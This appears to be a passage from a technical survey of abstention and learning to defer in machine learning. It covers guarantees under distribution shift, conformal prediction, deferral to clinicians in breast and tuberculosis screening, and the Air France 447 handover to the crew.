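The ranking term explains why calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, does little for the risk-coverage curve. Changing scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 may make them more accurate, but the system still accepts the same inputs first. On CIFAR-100, dividing all the logits by a constant, a common calibration method, greatly improved calibration but barely changed the gap. Calibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares the probability itself with 1 − c.

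Averaging the predictions of five networks narrowed the gap most. The score that did worst in the glaucoma study also came from several networks, but it measured the spread of their predictions, not the average. Kamath and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran one network 30 times with random parts switched off. At 80% accuracy, the model could answer 57.5% of questions using the average confidence, but only 24.5% using the variance. This is probably because the runs can all give an answer a 50% chance of being right, which makes the spread small even though the answer is doubtful.

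Rabanser and Papernot also tested their classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tumour slides from a new hospital. The gap widened as the shift became more severe. Their bound on the part of the gap due to shift depends on the distance between the training distribution and the new one, which a developer seldom knows before release.

### Groups that gain least from abstention

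Abstaining can lower the average error rate while raising it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested ordinary models on five datasets with misleading clues, including the CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI tasks from the group DRO experiments. Abstaining on the least confident predictions raised average accuracy on all five. On MultiNLI, answering only half the inputs raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

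To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1. The table shows the effect on three imaginary groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy after abstention | Share answered |
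|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the last group, most predictions are wrong and the wrong ones tend to be more confident, so abstention removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that when margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric distributions, abstention raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below. Real margins are often lopsided, and the results are then less regular. One dataset contains chest X-rays showing fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a tube. The models had learned to rely on the tube and did worst on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be awaiting treatment. For these patients, more abstention sometimes raised accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it.

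Abstentions can also be spread unevenly across groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, whose members would then receive fewer automated predictions. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that tracks pupils' learning abstained on 20% of cases overall. Its rate varied little by gender (19–22%) but rose with age, from 15–18% in school Years 5–8 to 22–29% in Years 9–11.

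*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) makes fairness part of the abstention rule by also rejecting predictions that look discriminatory. Jones and colleagues instead changed the training, applying the same confidence thresholds to models trained with group DRO. These models were about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. More abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, at about the rate expected if right and wrong answers were spread randomly across the groups. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays, and the method still needs group labels for the training data.

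## Abstention guarantees that hold when the inputs change

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound on the error rate holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Some other methods have guarantees that still hold after the inputs change, but these methods reject more inputs, need more computation or guarantee less. Most of them also assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

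### Rejecting inputs on which good classifiers disagree

If a system fixes its threshold before receiving any test inputs, an adversary who finds one confident mistake can submit the same input thousands of times. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by giving the learner the unlabelled test inputs before it chooses which ones to answer.

The Rejectron algorithm takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. It assumes that one fixed rule from a known class of classifiers determines the correct labels for both.

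1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that also fit the training examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer whatever remains.

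Suppose a chemical is stable between two unknown temperatures. The training examples show it stable from 20 to 60 degrees and unstable at 10 and 75. If a fifth of the test inputs are at 70 degrees, some rule that fits the training data will disagree with h about all of them, so the algorithm rejects them. If only one test input in a thousand is at 70 degrees, the algorithm may answer it, because a mistake there would barely affect the error rate.

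The limit on errors holds because the true rule is a candidate in step 2. If h answered more than a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training example, because all the candidates agree on those, and it therefore seldom rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the system answers wrongly is at most 2ε, and the share of inputs from the training distribution that it rejects is at most ε, for

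ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is 2 in the temperature example. With δ at 5%, ε is 13% for 10,000 examples and 1.5% for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is the best possible in general. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much when the distribution stays the same.

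The error bound limits wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, not just of those the system answers. If the system trained on a million examples answered only 10% of the test inputs, the bound would allow almost a third of those answers to be wrong. The rejection rate on the test distribution can exceed the rate on the training distribution by up to the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If their supports do not overlap, this distance is 1 and the system may reject everything.

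Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on eight lower-case handwritten letters. This version trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejects inputs that clearly belong to the test set. Half the images in one test set were capitals, and half the images in another were near-copies of a few letters that an ordinary classifier had got wrong. On both sets, the method made few errors on the images it classified and rejected few inputs from the training distribution. Most of the test images it rejected were capitals or near-copies. SelectiveNet, which chooses what to reject without looking at the test inputs, had a reported error rate of 0.8% on the first set and 76.8% on the second.

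The labelling rule must stay the same because the proof assumes that the true rule fits the training data. When Covid-19 changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, the new correct rule contradicted the old records, so Step 2 would have excluded it and the algorithm could have kept answering by the old rule. Even a small mismatch weakens the possible guarantee. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on up to 1% of cases in both training and use, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate in use and the rejection rate on familiar inputs are both below 3.5%.

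Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method when the training data leave out a group of people, and would rather the developer collected better data. A system trained mostly on light-skinned faces, for example, might reject dark-skinned faces far more often.

### Rejecting the whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly needs the classifier with the fewest errors on some dataset, and finding it is computationally hard even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found faster algorithms by allowing a coarser kind of abstention. The learner examines the labelled training examples and the unlabelled test inputs, then accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

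- If it accepts, its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution.
- If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

The second condition rules out a learner that rejects everything, but it still allows rejection after a slight and harmless shift.

The basic algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of input features, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. It rejects if any moment up to some degree differs noticeably between the training and test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies by the polynomial's sign. This works for labelling rules that always lie between two polynomials whose values are close on average over the training distribution. The average squared gap between these polynomials depends only on moments, so if the moments match, the gap is also small on the test inputs. The algorithm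 needs no assumption about the test inputs because the two polynomials enclose the rule everywhere.

It does need a well-behaved training distribution, such as a bell curve, and the work grows quickly with the degree of the moments. With 100 features there are 5,150 moments up to degree two and about 4.6 million up to degree four. The problem is also much harder than ordinary learning for some classes, such as monotone rules, where switching a feature on can never change the answer from yes to no. Klivans and colleagues prove that learning these rules under the two conditions takes time exponential in the number of features, d, while ordinary learning takes time roughly exponential in √d.

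*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and meet a technical condition. For deeper networks with more general units, the bound on running time is exponential in the size of the first layer, so it has no practical use for large models.

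In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that rejecting whole test sets and judging each input are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if nothing is known about the training distribution. A learner that rejects a test set has found some difference between the training and test inputs. Their method uses such differences to divide the input space into regions. In some regions the learner accepts, and the system uses its classifier. In others nearly all the inputs come from the test distribution, and the system rejects them. In the rest nearly all come from the training distribution, so few test inputs fall there and the system can give any answer.

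Without assumptions on the training distribution, even classifiers with a flat boundary are therefore probably intractable to learn in this way, since an efficient method would also solve a problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. These classifiers become tractable to learn if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before it sees the test set.

With a well-behaved training distribution, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made rejection of single inputs much faster for several classes. They also bound the errors when no classifier fits perfectly. Take the classifier with the lowest combined error on the training and test distributions, and suppose it is wrong 1% of the time on each. If no classifier does better in training, and the system may reject 10% of familiar inputs, the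 bound on errors in use is

1% + (1% + 1%) / 0.1 = 21%,

plus a term that shrinks with more data. Allowing the system to reject half of all familiar inputs would lower the bound to 5%.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the corresponding bound for whole test sets. The usual definition lets a learner make three times as many errors as the best classifier even when nothing has changed, and the new one reduces this to twice as many. But both bounds include that lowest combined error, which Stavropoulos notes cannot generally be estimated without test labels. A learner can therefore accept a test set on which its classifier does badly if the labels have changed but the inputs have not.

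*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the idea of rejecting individual inputs to imitation learning, where an agent learns to imitate an expert. The agent can hand over to an expert when its actions have different effects than they did in training.

### Limiting the number of "don't knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) considers a learner that receives inputs one at a time rather than as a batch of test inputs, in an order that an adversary may choose. The learner either answers or replies "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output. The whole run fails if any answer is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The only other requirement is a limit on the number of "I don't know" replies. Since the guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, it also covers an agent whose own actions affect which inputs it receives next.

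For a finite class of rules without noise, the learner can use El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of answering only when all the rules that still fit the data agree. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules the learner says "don't know" at most N − 1 times. In one of the paper's examples, a regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner says "don't know" at most 89 times, although there are 1,024 possible groups of customers.

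For other classes the number is exponential. Suppose an alarm should sound only when every switch in some unknown subset of 40 is on. If the switches are arranged in 20 pairs, there are 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million, with exactly one switch on in each pair. For any one of these inputs, the alarm might depend on exactly the switches that are on, in which case it sounds for that input and none of the others. Learning that the alarm stays silent for one input therefore doesn't determine whether it sounds for the next, and a learner that must never be wrong could have to answer "I don't know" a million times. If mistakes are allowed, the learner can guess "silent" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most 41 times.

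Noise also increases the number of times the learner must abstain. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the learner may have to say "I don't know" up to 185 times. To estimate it to within 0.01, the limit rises to about 18,400. The guarantee also requires the true rule to be in the class.

The essay *Reliable prediction* considers this kind of learning for a system that predicts how people would answer questions. The system would use its predictions where they are reliable and collect human answers elsewhere. The alarm example suggests that people might have to answer a great many questions first.

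### Prediction sets instead of refusals

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that is likely to include the right one. Suppose a model predicts journey times, and its errors on nine past journeys were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 minutes. If these journeys and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest. An interval of 12 minutes either side of the prediction therefore contains the true time with a probability of at least 90%, whichever model is used. A very wide interval, or a set containing every label, amounts to an abstention.

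Statisticians use "coverage" to mean the chance that the set contains the true value. "Hit rate" is clearer here because coverage also means the share of inputs that a system answers. The guarantee applies only to the average hit rate, so the rate could be 95% on short journeys and 70% on long ones.

**Weighting by a known density ratio.** *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee when the distribution of inputs changes but P(y | x) does not. The method weights each past error by how much more common its input has become. Suppose the errors of 9 and 12 minutes came from long journeys, which are now three times as common relative to short ones. Errors from long journeys get a weight of 3 and errors from short ones a weight of 1. The new journey also gets a weight, which the method places on an infinite error because the journey's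 actual error is unknown.

For a new short journey, the total weight is 14. Errors of up to 12 minutes account for 13/14 of it, or 93%, so the interval is still 12 minutes either side. For a new long journey, the total weight is 16, and the same errors account for only 81%. No finite interval reaches 90%, so the method returns every possible journey time.

In an experiment on noise from aircraft wing sections, ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target had a hit rate of 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the hit rate under shift to 90.8%, but Tibshirani and colleagues had created the shift themselves and used the exact density ratio. Weighting also made the results vary more between trials, because uneven weights reduce the effective size of the calibration set. By a common formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the nine journeys have an effective sample size of about 6.8.

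The loss can be much larger if the developer wants a guarantee for their particular calibration set rather than an average over possible sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the density ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and about 1 for the rest. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats this calibration set as about 21 times smaller than it is. Like the weighted training loss, the method requires the test inputs to lie within the support of the calibration inputs, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes.

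Even when the density ratio is unknown, the hit rate falls by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions. If the target is 90% and the distance is 0.05, the hit rate is guaranteed to be at least 85%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Barber and others, generalises this to data that drift over time. The developer chooses weights in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases. The hit rate then falls by at most a weighted sum of distances. Each distance measures how much the distribution of the model's errors would change if the new case swapped places with one of the old ones.

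This bound also covers changes in P(y | x), but the developer has to know the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that estimating this distance is impractical when the two densities are unknown. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) describes a case in which the total-variation bound allows any hit rate, while a bound based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions still supports a 90% guarantee.

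**Adjusting after each result.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assume nothing about the data, but the system must learn the true value after each prediction. It then changes the miss rate that it aims for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.05. If αₜ falls below zero, the set includes every value and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Since αₜ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, there must be close to one miss for every nine hits in the long run.

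With these settings and αₜ starting at 10%, the average miss rate after T predictions is within 181/T of the target. The gap is therefore at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. In tests on stock-market volatility, the method's miss rate stayed close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed α failed badly on shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

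A long-run average is a weak guarantee by itself. A system that returned every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would meet a 90% target exactly but be useless. Misses can also cluster just after a sudden change, when a wrong answer may matter most. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but bounding the hit rate itself over those periods requires that rate to change smoothly with αₜ.

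Forcing the average miss rate too close to its target makes prediction sets worse when the data are stable. An ideal predictor with a 10% chance of missing each time would make about 100,000 misses in a million predictions, with a standard deviation of 300. The rule above keeps the total within 181 of 100,000, so it must sometimes make sets too wide or too narrow just to correct the count. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that an algorithm can respect a limit on the gap between the average and the target and still match the error rate of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor, if the limit shrinks no faster than 1/√T, but that no algorithm can do so if the limit is tighter.

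### What each guarantee costs

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting single inputs | One labelling rule from a known class; test inputs available in advance | Few wrong answers in use and few rejections of familiar inputs | No fixed limit on rejections in use; hard computation |
| Rejecting a whole test set | Nearly the same labelling rule; for fast algorithms, a well-behaved training distribution | Low error on any test set it accepts | May reject after a harmless shift |
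| "Knows what it knows" | True rule in a known class; correct output shown after each "don't know" | With high probability, no wrong answers, whatever the order of inputs | Number of "don't knows" can be exponential |
| Conformal, weighted | P(y \| x) unchanged; density ratio known; no inputs outside the old support | Chosen hit rate on average | Wider or infinite sets; smaller effective sample |
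| Conformal, total-variation bound | A known limit on the distance | Chosen hit rate minus that limit | Distance hard to estimate; no use for large shifts |
| Conformal, adjusted online | True value shown after each prediction | Chosen hit rate in the long run, for any data | No guarantee for any single prediction or short period |

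## Handing the decision to a human

When a system abstains, a person usually has to decide instead, and that person can be wrong too. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, which is reasonable only if the person is equally reliable on every kind of case. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training the system to compare its own chance of being right on each input with the person's.

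### When an uncertain model should keep the case

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a model that looks for melanoma and can pass a case to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

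| Type of case | Model right | Doctor right | Who decides with an 80% confidence threshold | Who decides with learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% | 90% | Model | Model |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 65% | 55% | Doctor | Model |
| Condition the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | Model | Doctor |

If the three types are equally common, the system with the threshold is right 78% of the time. That is worse than the model alone (82%) or the doctor alone (81%). Learning to defer reaches 86%.

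Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the goal as a single loss for the model and the expert together. A classifier h names a label, a rejector r decides who answers (1 means the expert), and m is the expert's answer:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The loss counts the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the rest. To minimise it, the classifier should name the most probable label, and the system should defer when

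P(expert is right | x) ≥ max over labels y: P(y | x).

If the expert has the same error rate on every input, the deferral rule becomes a fixed threshold on the model's confidence, as in Chow's rule. The expert may also have information that is missing from the model's input, such as a patient's history. The left-hand side is then an average over all patients with the same input.

Consulting an expert takes time and money. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a penalty of α for each of the expert's errors plus β for each consultation. With α at 1 and β at 0.05, the expert's error rate would have to be at least five percentage points lower than the model's for deferral to be worthwhile.

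Under a deferral rule that maximises accuracy, the combined system can be less fair than either the classifier or the human. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier that flags offensive tweets. Its false-positive rates for tweets in African-American English and for other tweets differed by 0.226. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that deferred to this expert by comparing confidence scores.

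### Training a model to defer

Like any error rate, the joint loss changes in jumps, so developers minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate. Mozannar and Sontag add deferral to the network as one more output beside the labels. If p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and p_d the probability that it gives to deferral, the surrogate loss on a training case is

−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_d.

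When the expert is wrong, the network can lower the loss only by raising the probability of the correct label. When the expert is right, raising the probability of either the correct label or deferring to the expert lowers the loss, but the outputs must add up to 1.

Let e be the expert's chance of being right on inputs like x. The expected loss weights each label y by P(y | x) and deferral by e, and it is lowest when the outputs are proportional to these weights. Label y then gets P(y | x)/(1 + e) and deferral gets e/(1 + e). For the melanoma without pigment, the label probabilities are 65% and 35% and e is 55%, so the outputs are 0.42, 0.23 and 0.35. The top label scores higher than deferral, so the model keeps the case, as the optimal rule requires. Dividing by 1 + e doesn't change the order of the scores, so the model follows the optimal rule on any other input too.

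Theorists call this property consistency. It guarantees that minimising the surrogate leads to the optimal decisions if the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. It guarantees little for limited models or small samples, and nothing if the distribution changes.

A simpler approach is also consistent. It trains the classifier on its own, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers to the expert when that predicted probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is limited. Suppose an expert is excellent on one group of patients, and no straight line separates the ill from the healthy in both groups at once. A linear classifier fitted to all patients may do badly on both groups, but one that leaves the first group to the expert can do well on the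 second.

In 200 simulated problems of this kind, joint training was 6.4 points more accurate on average. It had this advantage only when the loss ignored the correct labels of cases that the expert got right. A model trained this way has not learned to label the expert's cases, so it cannot take them over if the expert is unavailable.

Joint training helped less on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a simulated expert who knew some categories perfectly and guessed at the others. The gain averaged about one point with the full training set, although it was nearly eight points in a test with 2,000 training images. A network trained with an earlier loss, adapted from Madras and colleagues, learned never to defer to the expert. The network could fit its training images, so its own training loss fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same.

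The earlier loss is not consistent, but minimising it is guaranteed to find an error-free combination of classifier and rejector if the available models include one. Mozannar and Sontag were unsure which guarantee mattered more in practice, and the 2024 paper on loss functions offers surrogate losses with both.

### CoDoC in medical screening

Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic AI system, because regulators approved it in a fixed form or the manufacturer keeps it closed. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an add-on for such systems. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic system's confidence score to decide whether to accept the system's answer or send the image to clinicians.

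CoDoC learns from past cases for which the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis are known. Suppose the AI would recall every woman with a certain score for further tests. Deferring helps if clinicians would correctly clear many healthy women with that score, and does harm if they would miss cancers. If the AI would clear the women instead, deferring helps when clinicians would catch cancers and does harm when they would recall healthy women. CoDoC estimates both effects, weights them by how much the designer cares about false alarms and missed cancers, and defers where the benefit outweighs the harm. Cancers are rare, so the estimates are noisy, and CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Searching directly for the best thresholds worked as well as this method on large datasets but worse on a small one.

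The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The researchers also tested CoDoC on mammograms from a US screening centre whose patients were not in the AI's training data. A third test used chest X-rays from Dhaka, where five commercial systems were used to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The table gives sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who are flagged) followed by specificity (the share of people without it who are cleared).

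| Screening task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, deferral to one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
| England, deferral to double reading | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| New US centre, one reader | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% | 50.0%, 91.2% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, manufacturer 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

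With deferral to double reading, false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

CoDoC significantly improved three of the five tuberculosis systems. To find out whether a better rule could have helped the other two, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test answers and defer in up to ten separate ranges of the AI's confidence score. It still gained very little. A deferral rule can only help if clinicians are right on cases that the AI gets wrong and the available information identifies those cases, which the confidence score did not do for these two systems.

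All these workflows were simulated on old records. The clinicians had made their decisions during routine screening, without an AI system referring to them the cases it was unsure of.

### Trials in breast screening

MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, tested a partial form of deferral in live use. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the AI chose whether one or two radiologists read each examination and also helped them detect cancers. The reading workload fell by 44%, and the programme found 29% more cancers without more false positives. At an interim analysis of 80,033 women, detection rates had been 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

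HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the trial's final results on cancers that appear between screening rounds, some of which the screening missed. Among about 106,000 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. But at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial does not show what happens when the AI decides alone. It also cannot separate the benefit of using AI to assign the right number of readers to each case from the benefit of using it to help detect cancer.

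In Germany, the PRAIM study examined AI in routine use at 12 screening sites with 119 radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that the AI marked examinations as normal or suspicious only when it was confident and otherwise made no prediction. A later review, *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, reports that 260,739 of the 463,094 women had AI-supported double reading. Their cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000, 17.6% higher than in the comparison group, and their recall rate was lower. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. Two radiologists still read the images, so when the AI abstained, they read them as usual.

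### Hard cases, old estimates and full queues

An expert's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, because a good deferral rule leaves the easy cases to the model. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a human labeller for CIFAR-10 photographs from the answers of real people. This labeller was right on 95.2% of all images. Their best system kept 51.7% of the images for the model, which labelled 99.2% of them correctly. Together, the model and labeller were right on 96.3% of all images, so the labeller must have been right on only about 93% of the deferred ones. A designer who assumed 95.2% for the deferred images would have expected an overall error rate of 2.7%, but the actual rate was 3.7%. Real people might do worse, since the simulation leaves out the fatigue of seeing one difficult case after another.

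The optimal rule allows for this, because it uses the expert's accuracy on each input rather than the average. But a system has to estimate that accuracy from past cases, and on unfamiliar inputs the estimates for both the expert and the model may be wrong. CoDoC has another weakness. It never receives the image, so it treats unfamiliar images with confident scores, such as the dogs that a network labelled as trucks, the same way as familiar images with those scores.

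For the new US centre, Dvijotham and colleagues retuned CoDoC on local cases with known diagnoses, and they report that as few as 40 could be enough. Only 1.6% of the local cases were cancers, so a random sample of 40 would usually include at most one, and a hospital would have to select the cases carefully. A change of readers was less of a problem. In the English data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity, the specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not been tuned on. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) treats changes in the experts as a separate problem.

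A system may need recalibration even after a large test. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, found a distribution shift, and had to reset its thresholds.

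A shift can also overwhelm the people who receive the deferrals. Suppose ten clinics each use a system like Sadib and colleagues' thyroid classifier, whose referrals rose from 31% to 84% on a second dataset. Each clinic has 100 images a day, and they share a team of radiologists who can read 400. On a normal day, the team receives 310 images. If one clinic buys a new scanner and its referrals rise to 84%, the total is 363, which the team can still read. If all ten clinics buy the scanner, the team receives 840 images a day and has a backlog of 2,200 after five days. A team with enough spare capacity to handle shifts that happen separately can therefore fall far behind when many systems are affected at once, and systems that share a design and training data are likely to defer on the same inputs.

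*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on clinical trials, warns that autonomous screening can pass burdens to services without the capacity for them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method for controlling how deferrals are distributed among experts, but this does not help when every expert is busy. If human time is short, the system should defer the cases where the human adds the most, which may not be the ones where the model is least certain. A radiologist's time is better spent on a case where it raises the chance of a correct answer from 75% to 95% than on one where the chance rises from 60% to 65%.

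Deferral can also reduce the human skill it relies on. In the English simulation with one reader, CoDoC needed 0.15 human readings per case. A radiologist who used to read 5,000 mammograms a year would read 750 if the same staff shared the remaining work. CoDoC's estimates of human accuracy come from readers with a full workload, so the estimates would become outdated if less practice made those readers less accurate.

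### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers detected inconsistent readings, the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at night near thunderstorms while the captain was resting.

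| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
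| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The engines and control surfaces worked throughout, but the crew never recognised the stall.

The disconnection was defensible as an abstention, since the autopilot could no longer rely on its airspeed data. The design then depended on the crew to diagnose the fault quickly and, where necessary, set a safe pitch and thrust. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and that neither the airline nor the other organisations involved had noticed this. The safety case had therefore overestimated how well the human expert would perform, although evidence to correct the estimate already existed.

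The copilots had also had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Automation normally flew the aircraft at that altitude, so when it could not handle the conditions, the copilots had to use a skill they had not practised.

After the handover, the crew had little help diagnosing the problem. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and BEA thinks that it may have led the crew to believe their actions were right. The stall warning was also misleading, because the computers rejected the measurements behind it when the indicated speed was very low, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.

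The original fault made the left-hand speed display wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right-hand one for at most 61. But the crew's inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe flying limits less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain could return to the cockpit.

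## Why doing nothing is not always safe in a sequence of decisions

When the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected, somebody still had to fly the aircraft. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, so it does not account for what happens afterwards. A penalty known in advance is reasonable for a classifier that declines to label a photograph, because the photograph does not change.

In a Markov decision process, abstaining is one more action. If a₀ stands for abstaining, its value in state s is

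Q(s, a₀) = r(s, a₀) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of carrying on from the next state. The cost of abstaining is the amount by which the best other action beats this value, so it changes from state to state. To calculate it, the system needs to predict what will happen after it abstains. But it is considering abstention because the situation is unfamiliar, which is when its predictions are least reliable.

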